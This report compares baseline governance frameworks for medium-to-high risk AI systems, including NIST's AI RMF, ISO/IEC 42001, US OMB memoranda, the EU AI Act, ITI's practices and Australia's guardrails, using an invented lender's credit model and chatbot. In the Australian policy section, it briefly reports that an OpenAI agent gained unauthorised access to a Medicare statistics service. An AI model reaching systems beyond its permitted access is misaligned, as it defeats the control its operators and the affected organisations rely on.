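# Baseline governance frameworks for medium-to-high risk AI systems and their relation to risk-management standards

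## What a baseline framework is and which standards it builds on

A baseline governance framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a minimum set of requirements that every AI system above a stated level of risk must meet, whatever other rules apply to it. Governments write such frameworks for their own agencies and for companies, and some companies write their own. Medium-to-high risk systems are those that the law does not ban but whose failure or misuse could seriously affect people's rights, safety, money or access to services. "AI system" has a broad meaning here. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as any engineered or machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, which includes simple credit-scoring models as well as chatbots.

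### A floor for risky systems

A baseline sets minimum requirements. If an organisation does not meet them, its system does not go into use, or comes out of use if it is already running. Best practice describes what a well-run organisation with enough money and time would do, and an organisation can fall some way short of it and still behave acceptably.

The US federal government has a working example in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office that orders agencies to apply minimum risk-management practices to "high-impact AI". An agency must have a plan to take such a system out of use when it performs below an appropriate level, and must stop using the system if the agency cannot properly mitigate the risk. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *OMB Issues Memorandum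 on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a system is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. ML Strategies (2025), a policy consultancy, lists decisions on credit, housing, insurance and employment among those that qualify.

The definition says "whatever else applies" because a baseline adds to existing rules rather than replacing them. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), the memorandum that Vought's replaced, left every existing risk rule in place and added new minimum practices, so an agency could not meet its AI obligations just by following its privacy procedures. An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive parts of the risk requirements for an individual application through a set process. This seems reasonable,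 since a baseline can still be effective with a few exceptions if a named official has to grant each one.

A baseline framework covers only medium-to-high risk systems because testing, documentation and review take staff time, and an organisation that gives its spam filter the same scrutiny as its loan decisions will soon scrutinise both badly. Regulators recognised this long before AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes risk-based regulation as directing effort at the activities that pose the greatest risk and reducing the burden on the rest. Vought likewise reminds agencies to keep their practices in proportion to the risk they expect from the intended use. The drawback is that a system just below the threshold may get hardly any attention, so the choice of threshold matters a good deal.

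### Two invented cases

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the requirements. In the first, a lender receives 40,000 consumer loan applications a year, or about 160 every working day. It uses a model bought from a software company to recommend approval or refusal for each application. An error affecting one applicant in a hundred would affect 400 people a year.

The same lender runs a chatbot that answers questions about loan terms. The chatbot uses a general-purpose language model, which learned from very large amounts of text and has many uses.

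The credit model is the high-risk case. A wrong refusal can cost someone a car or a home repair, and the applicant has little chance of seeing why it happened. Official lists on both sides of the Atlantic agree about this kind of use: the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, names the assessment of creditworthiness as high-risk, and the American high-impact category includes access to credit. (Vought's memorandum binds federal agencies only, so it would not reach a private lender. It still shows what officials regard as serious.)

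The chatbot is the medium-risk case. It makes no decisions, but a customer who gets a wrong answer about the early repayment charge may take a loan she would otherwise have turned down, and the lender may not find out for months.

### Who has duties

The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds a system or puts it on the market. For the credit model, this is the software company, which knows what data went into the model and how it performed in tests. The deployer uses the system in its own work. Here that is the lender, which knows who its applicants are and what its staff do with a recommendation. Neither knows enough to judge the risk alone, which causes most of the practical difficulty in dividing duties between them.

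The applicant is the affected person. A baseline exists largely to protect her, so it gives her no duties, though it may give her rights, such as the right to an explanation or an appeal. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) uses a wider term, "interested party", which also includes people who only believe that a decision affects them. An auditor, who is outside the organisation, checks whether it does what it claims in its documents. A regulator sets or enforces the legal requirements and can impose penalties.

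The chatbot adds another party, because the company behind the language model probably knows nothing about this lender or its loans.

NIST calls everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life "AI actors" and gives them a "joint responsibility" to determine whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose. This principle is sound but weak as a rule, because when a credit model refuses the wrong people, the lender and the software company that supplied it can each blame the other. A baseline therefore has to assign each duty to a particular party. The EU AI Act does so by role, with separate duties for providers, deployers, importers and distributors. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has its own roles, which according to Dhiman include the AI producer, customer, partner and subject. The two lists do not match exactly, so an organisation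 that works with both has to record which role it holds under each.

### Four kinds of document

People who work on AI governance often use "standard", "framework" and "regulation" interchangeably. The table below covers four kinds of document, which differ in what they govern and in what happens to someone who ignores them. The first three rows draw on Dhiman's comparison.

| Kind of document | Example | What it governs | Usual proof of following it | Consequence of ignoring it |
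|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act | AI systems, by intended purpose, and the roles of the parties | Conformity assessment and technical documentation | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Voluntary framework | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The work of managing risk over a system's life | The organisation's own records and its own word | None directly, though agencies and buyers may insist on it |
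| Certifiable management-system standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | A certificate from an outside body | No certificate, and pressure from customers and contracts |
| Technical standard for a product | A helmet standard with an impact test | The product | Test results | Depends on whether a law or contract refers to it |

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews by which an organisation runs some part of its work. A management-system standard therefore covers how the organisation works, whereas a product standard covers the product itself. A helmet standard, for example, specifies how hard a blow the helmet must absorb and how a laboratory should deliver it. An equivalent standard for credit models would specify how to measure wrongful refusals and set a limit on them.

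Buyers easily miss this difference. *Traccia* (2026), a proposal for software that collects evidence about AI systems, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, an auditing scheme common among US software suppliers, define processes for an organisation but provide no way to obtain technical evidence about a product. If the software company shows the lender an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the lender learns that the company has a procedure for testing its models and that an auditor has looked at it, but not how often this model refuses people who would have repaid. The certificate also does not establish legal compliance. Dhiman calls it a "category error with liability consequences" to use a voluntary certificate as evidence of compliance with a statute.

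A voluntary framework has a different gap. According to *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a formal licence for high-risk systems, an organisation can follow the NIST framework completely and still not know whether its system is safe enough to use in a hospital or a power grid, because the framework contains no thresholds or decision rules. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where regulators issue certificates of airworthiness, and banking, where they impose capital requirements. The contrast is overdrawn, since regulators in both fields also require risk management, but the paper is right about the missing thresholds. NIST leaves it to the organisation or the law to decide, for example, how many wrongful refusals the lender may accept.

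A baseline can sit in a statute, a purchasing contract or a company's own policy. The two White House memoranda fit none of the table's rows well. They bind federal agencies, but Vought's text expressly creates no rights or obligations for the public. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-review article, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for such tools, which turn general principles into structures and procedures that an organisation can act on. The term describes most baselines quite well. They take a method from a framework or a management-system standard and add the requirements and grounds for refusal that those documents leave out.

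### The two standards and their lineage

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. Congress had directed the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST developed the text with companies and the public through three workshops and two drafts. The framework is voluntary and can be used in any sector and for any application. One part explains how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy. The other, the Core, groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions under these functions are not a checklist and need not follow a set order. The Generative AI Profile, a companion document published in July 2024, covers systems like the lender's chatbot. NIST is now revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST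 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, and organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI in them can adopt it and seek certification. Its clause numbers and core definitions match those of ISO's other management-system standards, so a lender that already runs its information security under ISO/IEC 27001 can extend its existing system. The standard deliberately gives little detail on risk management. It avoids specific guidance on management processes and invites organisations to use "generally accepted frameworks" and their own experience. The AI RMF can supply the missing detail. Europe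 has since adopted the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, and *Information technology* (iTeh Standards, 2026) lists the Slovenian edition. European adoption does not by itself give the standard any force under the AI Act.

Both documents come out of general risk management. Dhiman traces a line from ISO 31000, which gave organisations a common vocabulary for risks of every kind, to ISO/IEC 23894, which adapted that vocabulary to AI. The AI RMF then arranged the work by function, and ISO/IEC 42001 placed it inside the plan-do-check-act cycle of earlier management standards, in which an organisation plans a measure, carries it out, checks the result and corrects it. The three AI documents all date from 2023, however, so they are closer to contemporaries than to successive stages.

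NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 also share terminology. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard of AI terms, and ISO/IEC 42001 takes its terms from the same standard. This is one reason the same work can often be used for both.

Later standards count losses to a wider range of people as risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a lender applying it tends to consider its own objectives, which are threatened by bad debts, fines and lost customers. If its model wrongly refuses an applicant, the lender loses a little interest and may not record the loss in its risk register at all. The AI RMF includes harm to individuals, communities and society from the start. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment, a written study of how a system could affect people and society, alongside the ordinary risk assessment.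 For a baseline meant to protect applicants, the impact assessment may be the most useful part of either document.

### "Super intelligence" in US government documents

Recent US federal documents often use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. The change follows an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST (2026), for example, released its November 2026 draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems as an "SI Report". In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that officials mostly complied but that both terms were still in use, sometimes on the same web page. California has ordered its own agencies to keep "artificial intelligence".

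The order changes the term but not what it covers, because it uses the existing statutory definition of AI. As the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless they are amended. The law may change later, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. Until then, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, organisations have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. The new term is easy to misread because "superintelligence" in the technology industry normally means a hypothetical machine that surpasses the best human minds. A compliance officer at the lender could read a federal notice about SI and conclude that it didn't apply to a credit model, even though the order's definition plainly covers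 one. This report therefore uses "AI", as the statutes and both standards do.

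## What existing baselines require and what they share

Four of the baselines that governments and companies have written cover the range fairly well. The White House budget office has one for federal agencies, and the European Union (EU) has one in its AI Act. In 2024, the technology trade association ITI published one for its industry, and Australia's government wrote one for any organisation that chooses to follow it. Only the White House and EU baselines are binding, but all four overlap a good deal in what they require.

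### Seven practices for US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which Vought issued in April 2025, contains seven minimum practices for high-impact AI and describes them as an "initial baseline" that agencies may build on. A federal agency that makes loans would have to follow all seven if it bought the same credit model as the lender.

Before using the model, the agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. When software companies keep their code and training data private, as they often do, the agency has to test from outside, either by querying the system and observing the outputs or by giving the company test data and receiving the results. The second method is weaker because the company runs the test on its own product.

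The agency must also complete an impact assessment before use. It covers the model's purpose, its expected benefit over the existing process, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The official who accepts the risk then signs for it after receiving the reviewer's comments. The signature may be the most useful part of the document, because if the model later refuses the wrong people, the agency can identify who accepted that risk.

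Once the model is running, the agency must watch for falling performance, security problems and possible breaches of privacy or civil-rights law, including any caused by changes in the data or in how staff use the model. Staff who operate it need regular training specific to that system. Human oversight must suit the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. A footnote gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. Waiting for a person to approve it would defeat its purpose, so the agency must ensure oversight and accountability another way.

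Agencies must give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and may adapt an existing appeals process to do so. They must also give end users and the public a way to submit feedback, and use that feedback in their decisions. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that issued the memorandum, recommends collecting feedback through usability tests, customer surveys, public hearings and requests for comment.

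Several of these duties are conditional. Appeals and feedback are required where "appropriate", monitoring tests where "feasible" and fail-safes where "practicable", and the agency itself initially decides whether each condition is met. An agency could therefore refuse a person's application and decide that an appeal is inappropriate in her kind of case.

The rules on exceptions are tighter. Agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document that they followed the practices, and an agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a practice, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground is loose,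 since an agency short of testers could claim that almost any delay impedes critical operations. The main check on it is publicity, because the agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification. The officer must also renew each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, provided that people can opt in and out where possible and that the agency applies the practices where it can.

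### The EU's requirements for high-risk systems

The AI Act puts most of its requirements on the provider, here the software company, and a shorter set on the lender as deployer. It applies to providers that sell into the EU from anywhere in the world, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The main articles are these:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
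- Article 10, data: the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: before selling the system, the provider writes up how it works and how it meets the requirements, and keeps the file current.
- Article 12, logs: the system must record events automatically, so that someone can later trace what happened.
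- Article 13, information for deployers: the provider supplies instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks.
- Article 14, human oversight: the design must allow people to understand the system's output, disregard it and stop the system.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of each and keep to it.
- Article 17, quality management: the provider runs its work under written procedures, with clear responsibility for each part.
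- Article 26, deployers: the lender follows the instructions, gives oversight to trained people with authority to act, monitors the system, keeps its logs, and tells applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.
- Article 27, fundamental rights: public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score creditworthiness, assess the effect on people's rights before first use.

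Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act concern the quality of the product, which M-25-21 covers only briefly. They set no numerical thresholds, so "appropriate" accuracy could mean one wrongful refusal in a hundred or one in ten. The provider is the first to judge what is appropriate, and the EU expects technical standards to supply the detail.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for systems like the credit model. The contents changed much less. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator, describes the changes as mainly a matter of deadlines, supervisors' powers and legal clarity. One amendment bears directly on Article 10. A company usually needs data on ethnicity to find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently,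 but European privacy law restricts the use of that data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments widen the legal basis for using it to detect bias.

The lender's chatbot would most likely fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the Act, it would need to do little more than tell customers they are talking to a machine.

### A trade association's seven practices

ITI's *AI Accountability Framework* is an 11-page document for developers and deployers. Burgan, a reporter who covered its release, lists the seven practices that it calls "baseline":

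- assessing risks and impacts early and continuously during development
- testing frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, for vulnerabilities before release
- documenting the system and sharing information with others in the supply chain
- explaining the system to end users and telling them when they are dealing with AI
- using training data that is secure, accurate, relevant, complete and consistent
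- building in security from the start
- appointing AI risk officers and training the staff who work with AI

ITI presents these practices as things that companies should do and are already doing. This makes the framework a credible description of what is feasible, but it also means that the baseline requires roughly what ITI's members already do. The credit model is not a frontier model, so the testing practice, as Burgan lists it, would not apply to it. The list also omits human oversight and appeals. The framework promotes "auditability", under which an organisation keeps the documentation of its risk assessments. An auditor could then check the work, though none of the seven practices requires an audit.

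### Australia's ten guardrails and the shorter guidance

Australia's baseline has ten parts, or "guardrails", and appeared in September 2024 in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). They require an organisation to:

1. set up an accountability process with an overall owner for AI
2. run a risk-management process
3. protect its systems and manage the quality and origin of its data
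4. test before deployment and monitor afterwards
5. keep people able to intervene
6. tell end users about AI-enabled decisions and AI-generated content
7. give affected people a way to challenge uses and outcomes
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance
10. engage stakeholders and evaluate their needs

The voluntary standard creates no new legal duties, but the department's explanatory page, *The 10 guardrails*, describes strict requirements and often uses the word "must". An organisation has to adopt all ten guardrails to claim full adoption, and its leaders cannot delegate or outsource accountability. Tests have to use acceptance criteria that the organisation has clearly defined. For the credit model, this would mean deciding how many wrongful refusals are too many before anyone sees the results, which is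 harder and more honest than deciding afterwards that the results are fine.

The government published the standard alongside a plan to make similar guardrails compulsory for high-risk uses, set out in the department's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). Nine of the ten guardrails in each set closely matched. The tenth compulsory guardrail was a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the requirements, while the tenth voluntary one was stakeholder engagement. An organisation that followed the voluntary standard would therefore have done most of the work of complying before any law was in place.

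In October 2025 the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) reduced the ten guardrails to six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. An appendix maps the old set to the new. Little of substance disappeared, because the right to challenge a decision and stakeholder engagement moved under "understand impacts", and the inventory of systems moved under "share essential information". The guidance also includes reporting serious incidents to regulators or the public, and describes reporting near-misses as good practice.

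The guidance is gentler in tone, however, and lets organisations start with the areas that matter most to them rather than do everything at once. This will probably lead more small firms to adopt it, but make it hard to tell who has met the minimum. The guidance is also better than the other baselines on medium-risk systems. It treats a chatbot as low-risk if it answers simple questions in business hours and a member of staff can watch it, but notes that the risks grow if the same chatbot answers harder questions day and night without supervision. The lender could make that change to its chatbot in an afternoon without buying new software.

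### The common core

The table compares the four baselines. "Not listed" in the ITI column means that the practice is absent from the seven in Burgan's account.

| Requirement | US agencies (M-25-21) | EU AI Act, high-risk | ITI | Australia, ten guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsibility | Official signs for the risk | Part of quality management | AI risk officers | Overall owner |
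| Risk or impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on data | In the impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | In monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training | Yes | For those who oversee the system | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | Frontier models | Yes |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
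| Human oversight | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Notice that AI is in use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information for the supply chain | Encouraged in purchasing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal or challenge | When appropriate | Explanation and complaint | Not listed | Yes |
| Public or stakeholder consultation | Where appropriate | No general duty | Not listed | Yes |
| Independent review | By a reviewer inside the agency | Outside body for some systems | Not listed | No, but records must allow it |
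| Registration | Public inventory | EU database | Not listed | Internal inventory |

Six requirements appear in every column in some form: named responsibility, a risk or impact assessment, data checks, security, records and staff training. Testing, monitoring and human oversight appear in full in the three government baselines, while ITI's list narrows or omits them. It makes sense to count all nine as the common core, because a risk assessment is guesswork without testing, and an organisation must monitor its system to know whether the assessment still holds.

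Baselines written by officials and by companies have much the same core requirements. This is only limited evidence that the requirements reflect the work of governing AI rather than politics, because the baselines draw on the same sources. The Australian department, for instance, aligned its guardrails with both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework.

The baselines differ most in what they offer people outside the organisation. An Australian lender that followed the ten guardrails would let a refused applicant challenge the decision. In the EU, the applicant has a right to an explanation of the system's role and can complain to a regulator. The AI Act itself gives her no appeal against the refusal, though European data protection law adds a right to human review of some fully automated decisions. American agencies must offer an appeal, subject to the qualifier already described.

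Consultation is even less common, and harder to do well. Few loan applicants will come to a public hearing about a credit model, so the lender would probably learn more from the complaints it receives and a short survey of applicants it rejected.

Independent review means something different in each baseline. The NTIA (2024), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, called for independent audits of high-risk systems. M-25-21 accepts a reviewer inside the agency, who is independent of the developers but not of the agency's interest in using the system. The AI Act requires an outside body to assess some systems, but the provider of a credit model carries out the conformity assessment itself.

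Registration requirements differ. American agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. EU providers must enter high-risk systems in a central database, though the 2026 amendments changed part of this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Australian organisations can keep their inventories internal. That is enough for the lender's own managers, but it gives journalists and researchers no way to look up which lenders use a faulty model.

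### How high the floor should be

Industry groups generally want practices that are voluntary or at least easy to adjust. In a paper on transparency, ITI (2022) urged policymakers to limit requirements to specific high-risk uses, draw on voluntary international standards and protect source code. The App Association's *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024) argues that review and oversight should be proportionate to demonstrated harms.

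There is a good argument for this, because a credit model and a hospital scheduling tool fail in different ways, and a rule detailed enough to catch the failures of one will waste effort on the other. A company can also revise its own practice in weeks, while a legislature may need years. Lenders already have to obey anti-discrimination and consumer credit laws, whether a clerk or a model makes the decision.

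Existing law mostly applies after the harm has occurred, and only if somebody notices it. Few wrongly refused applicants would ever learn that a model had misjudged them, and most would have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. "Demonstrated" harm is also a difficult test to meet, because demonstrating harm takes testing and monitoring. A voluntary baseline costs the most for companies that follow it. If the lender pays for tests and its competitor does not, the competitor can offer cheaper loans.

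Civil-society groups have pressed for binding duties. Accountable Tech (2023), with the AI Now Institute and the privacy group EPIC, offered a framework as an "antidote to self-regulation" to give policymakers enforceable measures. The case for binding duties is strongest from the side of a loan applicant, who did not choose the model, cannot inspect it, and is harmed by its mistakes while the lender keeps the savings. A legal right to human review protects her more than a promise the lender can withdraw next quarter. Even if she never uses that right, the lender has to keep someone available who can overturn the model's decision.

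However, a binding rule can produce a lot of paperwork and little protection. Dhiman describes a substantial literature criticizing the AI Act, partly for relying more on procedural conformity than on continuing, substantive assessment. A large bank can hire people to write the documents, but a small lender may give up a useful model, or keep using it without the documents and hope nobody checks. This is a serious objection to detailed rules but a much weaker one to a binding core. The law could require the lender to test for wrongful refusals, keep the results and offer a review, but let the lender choose the test. For the chatbot, voluntary practice and ordinary consumer law may well be enough.

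The two camps also differ less than their slogans suggest. In its 2022 paper, ITI supported giving users a way to review or challenge decisions, although none of its seven 2024 practices covers this. Civil-rights advocates have written their own voluntary guidance, such as the Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *The Innovation Framework* (2025), a guide for technology investors, developers and deployers.

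Governments have both loosened and tightened AI rules, sometimes within a year. In the US, the change of administration in 2025 altered the tone of federal guidance more than its structure. MeriTalk reported that the new memorandum closely follows the Biden administration's guidance, while an official fact sheet recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". In 2026, the EU delayed its requirements for high-risk AI systems but banned additional uses of AI in the same law.

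Australia has changed course most often. In December 2025 its National AI Plan dropped the compulsory guardrails. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reported that the government would rely on existing laws and concentrate on attracting data-centre investment. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the change "a major reversal". Supporters praised the focus on innovation, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, while critics warned that existing laws left organisations exposed when they automate high-stakes decisions.

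Seven months later the government turned back towards binding rules. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan for national AI standards, with legislation due in early 2027, and a list of priorities that includes a digital duty of care for AI companies and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The next step came after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics service in June. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (2026) reports that in November the government announced that developers of frontier models would have to assess risks, accept outside evaluation and report incidents, and that a new regulator would be able to impose penalties.

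Those November duties apply to the companies that build the most advanced models. An Australian lender that bought its credit model from a vendor would have no new obligations. The government has so far not revived the plan to make the ten guardrails mandatory for high-risk uses, although it has not yet decided the scope of the 2027 standards.

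## Deciding which systems the framework covers

A baseline applies only above a stated level of risk, so an organisation must first identify its AI systems and sort them by risk. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later. If a lender wrongly places its credit model below that level, it can skip every test and review in the baseline without breaking a rule.

### The inventory

An AI inventory is a list of every use an organisation makes of AI, with enough detail to judge each one's risk. Each entry should describe a use rather than a product. The lender might use one language model to answer customers, draft advertisements and summarise complaints, and these uses carry quite different risks. Under Vought's memorandum, federal agencies likewise list "use cases" and apply the requirements to the functions that rely on AI rather than to the whole computer system around them.

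Purchasing records are a good place to start, but they miss AI features that suppliers add to software the lender already has and tools that staff have found for themselves. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether banks' inventories include browser extensions, personal accounts on company devices and consumer tools outside the company network. A loan officer who pastes an applicant's bank statements into a free chatbot has created a new use of AI for which the lender has no contract. The lender will probably learn more about such uses by asking staff, and promising not to punish honest answers, than by searching its invoices.

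The length of the inventory also depends on what counts as AI. Vought's memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and its definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. It excludes nothing for being too simple, so a credit model with a dozen inputs counts. A private lender has good reason to also list rule-based software that makes decisions about people, because a fixed rule that refuses anyone who has moved house in the past year could turn away more applicants than the model does.

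The law firm Morrison Foerster has summarised new guidance for US bank examiners, which gives a good idea of what each entry needs. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is for and not for, who may use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank's inventory may then link these limits to an owner and to arrangements for monitoring. The lender's two entries might look like this:

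| Entry | Credit model | Customer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommend approval or refusal of consumer loans | Answer questions about loan terms |
| Not for | Business loans, setting interest rates | Telling customers whether they qualify, taking applications |
| Supplier | Software company | Language-model company |
| Owner at the lender | Head of consumer lending | Head of customer service |
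| Data it can reach | Application forms, credit files | Published loan terms only |
| What it can do alone | Nothing, since a loan officer confirms each decision | Send an answer to a customer |
| When staff step in | An applicant disputes a refusal, or the refusal rate jumps | A customer complains, reports money trouble or asks for a person |
| Risk level, with reason | High: affects access to credit | Medium: wrong answers can cost customers money |

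The "not for" row takes a minute to fill in and may prevent much argument, because staff can compare the system with a definite statement a year later.

### Lists of uses in the EU

The simplest way to sort an inventory is to check it against a list. Article 6 of the EU AI Act offers two routes to high-risk status. The route for products depends on Annex I, a list of EU product laws that includes those on lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess it. The route for uses depends on Annex III, which names particular uses in eight areas:

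- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness under essential services, so the credit model is high-risk. The same entry excludes models that detect financial fraud, even though a false accusation of fraud can harm an applicant more than an ordinary refusal. The chatbot does not appear in the annex.

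Under Article 6(3), a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must do one of four things: carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of human decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. Software that sorts loan applications by the type of form would probably qualify. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, but it must write down its reasons before it sells the system and show them to a regulator on request.

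Under the Act, a system whose use is listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal data to judge things such as someone's finances or behaviour. A credit model does this, so it is high-risk even if the software company describes it as mere preparation for the loan officer's decision.

A list makes it easy to predict which systems are covered. A small lender without a lawyer can quickly find its credit model in Annex III of the EU AI Act. But a list covers only the harms its drafters thought of. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III only within its eight existing areas, which do not include customer service.

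### The consequence test for US agencies

Vought's memorandum classifies systems by the effects of their output, in particular whether the output is a "principal basis" for a decision that affects rights or safety. This test can catch uses that nobody thought to list, but it leads to more argument over each one.

To reduce disagreement over the definition, the memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, police risk assessments of individuals, decisions on federal loans, detection of fraud against government services, and translation when the response is legally binding. An official who believes that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer can revisit the determination at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of each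 determination with its justification.

If a federal agency ran the credit model, it would have to presume that the model was high-impact. Having a loan officer confirm every decision would not be enough by itself to rebut that presumption, because under the memorandum a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. That rule seems right for a lender of this size. If two loan officers share 160 applications a day, each has about six minutes per application, which is enough to read a recommendation but hardly enough to form an independent view.

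How much weight makes an output a "principal" basis is still a matter of judgement, and a lender can collect evidence on it by counting how often its officers depart from the recommendation. If they do so twice in 160 cases, the model is deciding in all but name. (Or the model is very good and the officers have little to correct, so someone should also read a sample of the files.)

The chatbot would probably not be high-impact, since the agency makes no decisions based on its answers. This is less certain than it seems, however, because the categories presumed to be high-impact include people's ability to apply for federal loans as well as the decisions on their applications. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone she is not eligible may stop her from applying, and the records will not show a refusal.

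### Factors for US bank examiners

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The framework refers to AI as "super intelligence", as federal documents now do. Under the framework, a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much power to act the bank has given the system) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is.

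The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The example is a reason not to reserve scrutiny for the newest systems. Vought's definition of AI would exclude this agent because it follows only fixed rules.

Morrison Foerster lists more detailed factors from the framework, including whether a decision can be reversed, the financial effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data, how well the output can be explained, the scope of the system's permissions and its connections with other systems. The framework also gives an example of a method for turning such factors into risk tiers. Human oversight can take two forms. A "human in the loop" approves each output before anyone acts on it, while a "human on the loop" watches the system and can intervene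 in practice.

On these factors, the credit model has serious consequences but little agency, because a loan officer confirms each decision. If the lender let the model refuse applicants by itself, its classification should rise even if its code and error rate stayed the same. The chatbot has modest consequences and can only send answers. Its classification would rise sharply if the lender also let it change payment dates or close accounts.

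The framework would apply more to the chatbot than to the credit model. The OCC explains in a footnote that its separate principles on model risk apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, that is, models that do not produce text or images and do not act on their own. This group includes a conventional credit model. The principles come from OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), which also covers products that banks buy from vendors and replaces 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. A bank that read only the November framework could therefore misjudge which of its systems matters more to examiners.

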